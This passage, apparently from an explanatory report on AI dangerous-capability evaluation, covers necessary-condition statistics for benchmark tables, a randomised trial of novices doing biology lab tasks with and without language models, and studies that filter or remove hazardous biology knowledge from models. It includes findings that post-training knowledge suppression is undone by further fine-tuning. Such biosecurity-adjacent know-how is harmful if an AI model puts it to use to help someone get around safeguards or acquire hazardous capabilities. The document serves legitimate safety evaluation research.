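The effect size d for the whole table is 0.64. Of the 720 possible orders, 30 give an effect at least that large, so the p-value is 0.042 and the benchmark appears to be necessary. Within each generation, though, models with higher benchmark scores do not have higher hazardous-task scores.

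A fairer test shuffles the hazardous-task scores only among models of the same generation. That leaves 6 × 6, or 36, possible orders, and 30 of them again give an effect at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is now 0.83. The significant result came entirely from the difference between generations.

If each of the five models in the first example has a different level of ability, this test allows no shuffling, so the original order is the only one and the p-value is 1. The table then provides no evidence for the claim once general ability is held fixed, even though it looked strong before. To test the claim, evaluators would need several models at each level with different benchmark scores. With three models at each of three levels, there are 216 orders, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.005.

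The Epoch Capabilities Index could help match models by general ability. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the expected score at each level of the index. Evaluators could look for models that score far below the curve on exploit-writing and check whether any of them does well on the hazardous task. They should first recalculate the index without those two tests, because a low exploit-writing score would otherwise lower the model's estimated general ability.

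Matching does not make models independent, so evaluators should also check whether the result holds across developers.

### Criticism of the method and the replies

Critics and defenders of necessary condition analysis disagree most sharply about what a significant result means. In *Predicting the Significance of Necessity*, Sorjonen and Melin (2019) simulated data in which X was not necessary for Y but was sufficient, in the sense that high values of X ruled out low values of Y. The stronger this sufficiency was, the more often the permutation test gave a significant result. They considered this paradoxical for a method that looks for conditions that are necessary but not sufficient.

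In *Necessary Condition Analysis*, Dul, van der Laan and colleagues (2019) replied that these results were not false alarms. The test checks only whether the empty corner could be random, and in those simulations it was not. A significant result therefore does not prove necessity. Sorjonen and Melin (2022), in *An extended version of Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) allows more specific conclusions*, later tried to extend the method beyond this general finding.

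The reply is correct about the statistics, but it implies that the test is of little use for benchmark tables. Evaluators already know that benchmark scores rise together, so they learn almost nothing from ruling out randomness.

In a similar disagreement about correlation, critics argue that an ordinary correlation can create an empty corner, while Dul's online book shows, in its chapter *NCA's statistics*, that a necessary condition can create a correlation. Both are true, so finding a correlation does not refute necessity either. The scores alone can't show whether the correlation created the empty corner or a necessary condition created the correlation.

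Sorjonen and Melin also cite their earlier finding that skewed data can leave the corner empty even when X and Y are unrelated, if most cases have a high X and a low Y. This combination is common in AI evaluation, where many models do well on an old benchmark and few make progress on a hazardous task. ERIM's *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, a research institute page where the method's developers publish their replies, accepts the finding but says that the permutation test detects such cases. The test does detect them, because shuffling leaves the skew of both variables unchanged.

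Effect size also depends on how researchers measure the variables. In Feraco's simulations, increasing the number of questionnaire answer options from four to seven roughly doubled the average effect size (d), from 0.08 to 0.17, although the underlying relationship stayed the same. When the sample was restricted to part of the range, the average d varied from about 0.10 to 0.13 depending on which part. More reliable measurement lowered the average d. An evaluator who scores a network attack by seven milestones instead of four might get a different effect size from the same runs.

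The value of d also depends on the scale used for the scores. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps in a benchmark score need not be equal steps in capability. If evaluators squared the five models' hazardous-task scores, d would rise from 0.68 to 0.81, and if they took square roots, it would fall to 0.55. Neither change would affect the order of the models or the p-value. Evaluators should therefore not treat a particular value of d as a fixed property of a capability.

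The developers concede that the method can't correct measurement error. According to ERIM's *NCA limitations*, errors far below the ceiling do not affect the estimate, but errors near it do. In a benchmark table, the models on the ceiling are those that did best on the hazardous task for their benchmark score. If one of them refused half the benchmark questions, its true benchmark score is higher than the recorded one, and the ceiling is in the wrong place.

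The chapter *Data analysis* in Dul's online book defines an outlier as a case whose removal would greatly change the effect size, d. Model F, with a hazardous-task score of 70, is an outlier because removing it raises d from 0.25 to 0.68. Dul recognises that an outlier may be an error or show that a substitute exists. For a yes-or-no condition, he mentions an admittedly arbitrary rule that allows one exception in 20 cases. An evaluator should instead retest the model with better elicitation and keep it in the data unless the retest shows an error.

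According to ERIM's page, concluding that a condition is necessary requires theoretical support, a large enough effect and a significant test. In a table of benchmark scores, general ability can easily produce the large effect and the significant test, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the theory. Dul asks for an explanation of how the condition constrains the outcome, and accepts that observational data cannot guarantee causation. He recommends a randomised experiment where researchers can manipulate the condition. For language models, the closest equivalent is a removal test.

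## Novices in a biology laboratory, with and without a language model

Although researchers can't randomly assign skills to language models, they can randomize who gets to use the models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. They gave 77 people language models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet.

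The trial ran for eight weeks in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety and in using language models. The model group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

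The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells growing, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. Hong and colleagues chose cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production as the core sequence, and the trial's main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

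### Results

Only nine people completed the core sequence, 5.2 percent of the model group and 6.6 percent of the internet group. The counts for single tasks below are the ones that fit the published differences and ratios.

| Task | With a model (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measuring volumes** | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| **Cell culture** | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
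| **DNA assembly** | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| **Virus production** | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| **RNA measurement** | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **Core sequence** | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was larger (80 percent against 63 percent) and significant. But excluding people after randomisation can make the groups less comparable, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

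Two other results suggest that the models helped a little. The model group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to a model multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest increase is likely, but no effect or even a decrease remains possible.

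### Access to a model was not necessary

Four of the nine people who completed the core sequence had a language model, so the consistency of model access as a necessary condition is 4/9, or 0.44. The other five violate the condition because they succeeded without a model. Relevance is 76/149, or 0.51, because about half the participants had no model and could have succeeded without one. Internet access has a consistency of 1.00 but a relevance of 0, because everyone had it.

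Four people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools for help with the study, against the rules. Even if all four were among the five who finished, one violation of necessity would remain, which is enough to reject it.

This doesn't tell us whether a model raises the odds of success. If two groups are the same size and the success rate with a model is U times the rate without one, then:

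Consistency = U / (1 + U)

| Effect of the model on the success rate (U) | Consistency of model access |
|---|---|
| No effect (1) | 0.50 |
| Three times as high | 0.75 |
| Nine times as high | 0.90 |
| Nobody succeeds without it (infinite) | 1.00 |

A model that tripled novices' chances of making a dangerous virus would be alarming, but its consistency of 0.75 would be well below the usual threshold for necessity. Evaluators who want to know how much a model adds should therefore report U rather than consistency. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose this ratio as the main measure of how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. They treat an infinite value as a special warning because it means people can do something with the model that they could not do without it.

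For the core sequence, U is 0.79, but the interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is too wide to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without a model and 40 percent with one. They calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at the much lower rates they observed.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety research, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, for example a fivefold increase. They also ask researchers to test whether an effect lies within acceptable limits instead of reporting "no significant difference". By that standard, the trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase for these novices and models, but not against a doubling. In *Does frontier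 AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, similarly claims only some confidence that there was no large effect.

### What randomising access can show

General ability can make an irrelevant skill look necessary in a table of benchmark scores. Randomly choosing which novices get a model largely removes this problem, because the two groups should have similar abilities on average.

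It also limits the possible values of the probability of necessity (PN), here the chance that someone who succeeded with a model would have failed without one. In cell culture, about 69 of every 100 people succeeded with a model and 55 of every 100 without. At most 55 of those 69 would have succeeded anyway, so at least 14 needed the model, and PN is at least 14/69, or 20 percent. PN is at most 45/69, or 65 percent, because only 45 of every 100 would have failed without a model.

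These limits ignore sampling error, but they show that a model can be unnecessary for novices in general and still necessary for some of them. For the core sequence, the same reasoning allows any value from 0 to 100 percent, meaning that anywhere from none to all of the four people who finished with a model may have needed it.

Hong and colleagues randomised access to a model, but not how much or how well people used it. Some participants hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture. In AISI's own laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison shows the effect of heavier use, because people chose how much to use the model. Determined people may use it more and also succeed more often for other reasons.

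The trial also can't show which laboratory skills the core sequence requires. If all nine people who completed it had also passed the test of measuring small volumes, that could be due to chance. About 80 percent of all participants passed that test, so nine people chosen at random would all have passed it about 12 percent of the time. Even for a much rarer skill, if all nine had it, the result would be compatible with up to 28 percent of successes occurring without that skill.

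The trial's rules made some steps necessary. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so everyone who produced virus had already grown cells. Someone outside the trial might get cells from a colleague instead.

### Necessity depends on the actor

The five people who finished without a model still had a laboratory, materials, the internet and eight weeks of paid time. Hong and colleagues did not test whether novices could acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. The results therefore apply to novices who already have many of the things they need.

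*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses a metaphor of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs of the ladder are the actor's expertise, money, equipment, materials and other resources. A novice, an expert, a company and a state start with different rungs, and a model adds some of the missing ones.

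The same idea can be written with sets. Let R be the capabilities and resources that the harm requires, P what the person has, T what the tools provide, H what helpers provide and M what the model provides. The harm is feasible only if:

R ⊆ P ∪ T ∪ H ∪ M

Everything in R must come from at least one of the four sources. The model is necessary for an actor if it supplies something in R that none of the other three sources supplies.

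Suppose that a harm requires a sound plan, hands-on skill and a laboratory, and that a model can supply only the plan:

| Actor (constructed) | Starts with | Feasible without the model? | Feasible with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | Nothing | No | No |
| **Novice with a laboratory** | Laboratory | No | No |
| **Technician** | Laboratory, hands-on skill | No | Yes |
| **Expert** | All three | Yes | Yes |

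The model is necessary only for the technician. An evaluator who tested only novices or only experts would find that it made no difference to whether they succeeded, although experts might still work faster with it.

If a novice with a laboratory hires a technician to do the bench work, the model is enough to make the harm feasible. Suppose that 30 groups succeed. In 24 of them, the person using the model has hands-on skill, and the other six groups hire someone who has it. The user's own skill has a consistency of 24/30, or 0.80, but the skill of the whole team has a consistency of 1.00. Evaluators should therefore record what the whole team can do, and a developer who relies on users' inexperience has to consider whether those users could hire someone with the skill.

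The trial offers no evidence about such help. Hong and colleagues wanted to study novices working without outside assistance, so they blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post on them.

According to CSIS, researchers in 2026 used language models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 designs they tested were viable. The work required expert researchers, specialised models and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS therefore sees little immediate danger from novices, but notes that AI may increase the capabilities of a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider.

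People with some training may also gain more from an ordinary chatbot than complete novices do. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and better judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of model access on cell culture, but all their participants were beginners, so the trial hardly tests this idea.

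### The dispute over hands-on skill

Much of the reassurance about biological risk rests on the need for tacit skill, the practical know-how people usually acquire by doing laboratory work, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Bottleneck assessments depend on this kind of barrier, and people disagree about whether it will last as models improve.

The strongest evidence that it will is the gap between work on a computer and work at the bench. AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95 percent interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that odds ratio would imply success for about 54 percent of those with a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites another study in which models made novices 4.16 times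 as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Both figures are far higher than Hong and colleagues' laboratory estimate of 1.4.

The nature of laboratory work may explain this gap. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the virologist Michael Imperiale says that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, textbooks alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they learned some techniques better by watching than by reading. But anyone can watch the videos, which weakens the barrier posed by the need for practical skill.

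The trial contains further evidence against a lasting barrier. In the internet group, 55 percent succeeded at cell culture without a mentor or a model, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Of all participants, 83 percent failed at DNA assembly, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials.

Bad advice from the models was part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models often gave quick, plausible-looking answers that were wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, reread the participants' conversations with the models. They found frequent errors and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They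 also show a 2026 model recommending the right materials and method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

This seriously challenges the reassuring interpretation of the trial. If novices failed because the models misled them, better models could remove that obstacle without teaching any manual skill. However, accurate advice does not guarantee that a novice can complete an experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that models can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, and cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology work. Participants in the trial could use o3, but the model group still did no better on the core sequence.

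AISI's laboratory findings are more worrying. It reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that in mid-2025 models first outperformed experts at troubleshooting from photographs. Advice based on photographs could replace some of the visual judgement that beginners lack, though 40 percent of the model group in Hong and colleagues' trial never uploaded an image. But AISI's public summary gives no success rates for the laboratory tasks and no comparison with novices who lacked a model, so it can't show that the novices succeeded because of the model.

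In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio go further, arguing that the simplest form of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They warn against relying on inexperience for security. Their argument is expert judgement based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not an experimental result.

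People disagree partly because "hands-on skill is necessary" can mean two things. It can mean that people need the skill before they start, but the nine people who completed the core sequence are counterexamples, at least for these simplified tasks. It can also mean that people need the skill by the time they succeed, which may well be true, though they can acquire it along the way. Safety depends on how many people can learn enough, and how quickly. In eight weeks, 144 of 153 participants did not complete the sequence, although bad advice and lack of time may account for some of those failures.

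There is still little evidence on newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a hazardous biological project with either the developer's own model, Beam, or Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help is too strong, because a small comparison between two models can't show how novices would have done without either. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

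*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study, distinguishes gains in skill from gains in knowledge. A larger trial could test how the two interact by randomising both hands-on training and access to a model. These are two possible patterns, with invented completion rates:

| Pattern (constructed) | Neither | Model only | Training only | Both |
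|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The model replaces training** | 5% | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| **The model works only with training** | 5% | 6% | 30% | 50% |

If the model replaces training, a developer can't count on users' inexperience as a barrier. If it helps only people with training, inexperience still offers considerable protection, but the main danger comes from people who already have laboratory skills. Training is not strictly necessary in either case, because some people succeed without it.

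## Models trained without hazardous biology knowledge

Researchers can train a language model without a particular kind of knowledge, though they can't take practical skill away from a person who has it. If they train a second model in the same way but include that knowledge, any consistent difference between the two models should come from it. This tests whether the knowledge is necessary more directly than comparing benchmark scores across models that differ in many ways at once, because the researchers choose the difference.

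In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models without hazardous biology knowledge. They wanted a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download, but their design also serves to test whether that knowledge is necessary for harmful success.

### Filtering the training text

O'Brien and colleagues began with 15,231 scientific papers on topics related to biological threats. A language model listed specialised terms from the papers and then checked its own list, which left 6,178 terms. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed about 8 percent of the documents for the main phase of training and 9 percent for a shorter final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and rejected only about 5 percent of all the documents.

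All the models had the same structure, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models trained more than once on some of the text left after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model and with versions of it that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that tries to suppress knowledge after training by disrupting how the model processes hazardous text.

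O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone. They dropped those 405 questions. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the option it rates as the most likely reply.

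| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard-related questions, options shown** | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| **Hazard-related questions, options hidden** | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| **MMLU, an exam on many subjects** | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| **Average of MMLU and three other general tests** | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored about 25 percent on the hazard-related questions, the score expected from random guessing. Their general scores hardly changed. Two other combinations of the filters gave similar results.

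The filters might also have removed practice with exam questions, but that doesn't explain why the filtered models scored lower. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on almost 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two percentage points, and the gap of nearly ten points remained.

The gap also persisted under further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on hazard-related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' hazard scores, but it quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking. This suggests that filtering had kept the knowledge out of the models, while circuit breaking had mostly hidden it. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms.

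### Supplied text in place of stored knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one in two ways. The closed-book version included only the question, while the open-book version also included the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well on the open-book version.

The models therefore needed stored knowledge to do better than guessing on the closed-book questions, but not on the open-book questions, where they could use the supplied text instead. The open-book result may matter more to a developer, since many agents can search the internet. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could also read it without a model. But being able to find a passage doesn't guarantee understanding it, and a model may still help with understanding.

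The closed-book finding is not true by definition. A model can't recall a fact it never learned, but it could have worked out some of the answers from the general biology it did read. With the options hidden, the filtered models showed no sign of doing so.

Answering the questions also falls far short of causing harm. O'Brien and colleagues showed that models needed the missing text to answer them, but did not show that it is needed to cause harm.

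### Later work on filtering and removal

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

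Filtering words and phrases worked better than dropping whole documents. The largest model trained with words and phrases filtered out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were dropped, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but did not get noticeably worse in subjects far from medicine. Filtering words and phrases slightly lowered scores in biology, which is close to medicine.

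Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations and were scored by the rank correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, filtering lowered this correlation by 0.068 in the 650-million-parameter model and by 0.124 in the largest one. The smaller models showed no significant loss, and performance on other proteins stayed almost the same.

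When Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing data, the lost performance returned. This supports the view that the data had caused the difference, but they conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing only some viral families mainly affected performance on those families, so the model had not made up for the missing data by learning from related viruses.

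*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, in which developers steer biology knowledge into a designated set of parameters during training and then remove those parameters. In models trained on Wikipedia, this method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. It also suits a removal test because one training run produces versions of the model with and without the knowledge.

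Other researchers suppress knowledge in a finished model, which takes much less compute than training a new one. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a method that changes the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a model's score fell from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.9 to 58.1 percent. These scores resemble those from filtering, but similar scores don't show that the knowledge is equally absent. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing methods for removing knowledge after training are weaker than they appear.

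### The probability of necessity

A removal test also makes it possible to estimate the probability of necessity (PN), the share of successes with the capability that would have been failures without it. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the success rate with the capability and p<sub>0</sub> the rate without it:

PN = (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) / p<sub>1</sub>

This formula requires two assumptions, which Tian and Pearl discuss in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). One is no confounding, meaning that the runs with and without the capability do not differ in anything else that affects success. The other is monotonicity, meaning that any attempt that would succeed without the capability would also succeed with it.

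Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts with the capability and 4 of 100 without it. If the capability never makes an attempt fail that would otherwise succeed, the 4 attempts that would succeed without it are among the 40 that succeed with it. The other 36 depend on the capability, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 36/40, or 0.90.

Confounding can make this figure far too high. If the model without the capability is also weaker in general, that weakness causes part of the drop to 4 percent. If an otherwise equally able model without the capability would have succeeded 20 percent of the time, the true PN would be 0.50.

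The formula is less sensitive to monotonicity, the other assumption, which is that having the capability never makes an attempt fail. A capability can cause failure if, for example, an agent spends all its time writing an exploit and never looks for the password in a nearby file. Suppose that two of the four attempts that succeed without the capability would fail with it. Then only two of the 40 successes would have happened anyway, and PN is 38/40, or 0.95. If there is no confounding, PN can be anywhere from 0.90 to 1 without monotonicity, so the formula gives the lowest possible value.

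The same language model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so there may be no definite answer to whether a particular run would have failed without the capability. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) therefore uses a version of monotonicity in which the capability never lowers the *chance* of success in any situation. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives similar limits for outcomes with several grades, such as the number of milestones an agent reaches.

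A PN of 0.90 does not make the capability strictly necessary, because 4 percent of attempts succeed without it. An attacker can also try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>, or 87 percent. The relevant figure for a model that lacks the capability is still p<sub>0</sub>, the success rate without it.

PN also depends on how easily a model can succeed by luck. With the options hidden, the unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study scored 36.3 percent and the strongly filtered one 24.4 percent, which gives a PN of 0.33. Most of the correct answers could have been guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the unfiltered model knew about 15 percent of the answers and the filtered model none, so PN for answers that were not guesses is about 1. With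 the options shown, the formula gives 24 percent for the unfiltered model and 14 percent for the filtered one, so PN is 0.42. The filtered model may have found clues in the options, or it may have kept some of the knowledge.

### What a sound removal test requires

This constructed example shows the comparisons that a full test would include:

| Version of the model (constructed) | Successes in 100 runs |
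|---|---|
| **Intact** | 40 |
| **Without some unrelated knowledge** | 39 |
| **Without the capability** | 4 |
| **With the capability restored** | 38 |
| **Intact, with internet search** | 42 |
| **Without the capability, with internet search** | 31 |

Evaluators first have to confirm that the capability is gone. One low score isn't enough, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at chance in one question format and above chance in another. Evaluators should use several kinds of question and strong elicitation. If the capability were only hidden and reappeared during the hazardous task, they would wrongly count the model's success as evidence that the capability isn't necessary.

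They also have to check that the model's general ability is intact, because a model that can no longer do anything will fail the hazardous task too. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) warns that low accuracy on WMDP is not enough evidence that a model has forgotten selectively. The most useful checks are on neighbouring subjects, where damage is most likely, as Rathi and Radford found with biology. Another control is to remove a similar amount of unrelated knowledge. In the example, this results in only one fewer success, so removing knowledge does little harm in itself.

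Restoring the capability should bring success back. If it doesn't, the removal probably damaged something else that the task requires. Maiwald and colleagues ran this check by restoring the viral data. The open-book questions are a weaker version of this check, because they show that the filtered models could still understand and use biological text.

Evaluators should also repeat the test with substitutes for the capability, such as internet search, and give both versions of the model the same access to them. In the example, the PN falls from 0.90 without search to (42 − 31)/42, or 0.26, with it, so the capability matters much less to an attacker who is online.

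Finally, evaluators should repeat the whole test on other models. Testing one pair of models, even with thousands of questions, provides evidence about only that pair, and two training runs can differ by chance. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, which they say makes them less certain about differences between sizes.

### Removing knowledge, a tool or reasoning time

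Removing hazardous knowledge cleanly is expensive. A $476,000 computing contract covered the training runs for O'Brien and colleagues' project, whose models were much smaller than frontier models. The line between hazardous and ordinary biology is also unclear, because the same paper may contain both.

Tools are much easier to remove than knowledge. An evaluator can switch off a password-cracking program for a random half of the runs, which rules out confounding, and switch it back on afterwards. But this tests whether the program is necessary, not whether the skill of cracking passwords is. An agent may still succeed by writing its own program, which the transcripts would show.

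Evaluators can cut reasoning time by degrees, for example by limiting an agent to half or a tenth of its usual tokens, to see whether success fades gradually or collapses below a certain point. But a shorter limit affects planning, checking and recovering from mistakes at once, so it also reduces general ability. A failure shows that the agent needed more time but doesn't identify which skill it needed the time for. An attacker can also usually buy more reasoning time.

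The best test depends on the decision it will inform. A developer who plans to release a model without certain knowledge should test the model with that knowledge removed, even though this takes the most resources. Testing with a tool switched off is more relevant to a company that controls its users' access, since anyone who downloads a model can add the tool back.

### From small models to large ones

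The main objection to these studies is that their results may not hold for larger models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the models passed 50 percent on the original WMDP-Bio questions, and the models can't carry out complex tasks. A model with 500 billion parameters, about 70 times as large, might work out missing facts from related ones or learn them from the few documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford also raise this possibility, and suggest that filtering could become less effective again in sufficiently capable models. They add that a few examples found through a search tool might also be enough.

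One reply is that filtering has so far had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this trend, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for proteins. They also cite a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that reports it in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models is good evidence that larger models still depend on the missing data, at least up to a few billion parameters. It is weaker evidence that filtered models will remain harmless, because they can improve while the gap widens. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 in Maiwald and colleagues' unfiltered models and by 0.071 in their filtered ones. If a hazardous task requires a fixed level of skill, a large enough filtered model might still reach it. Developers should therefore report the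 filtered model's score at each size as well as the gap.

Another reply is to limit the claim to models of the size tested and repeat the test as models grow. This is honest but helps little with a model that is already much larger. Developers could suppress the knowledge in that model after training, provided they check how thoroughly it was removed. If the model then succeeds at the hazardous task, they still have to find out whether it used a substitute or recovered the knowledge.

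A test at full size would be the most convincing reply. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version with the full knowledge. That developer would already have the two models needed for a removal test, and could give both the same hazardous proxy tasks, with and without search.
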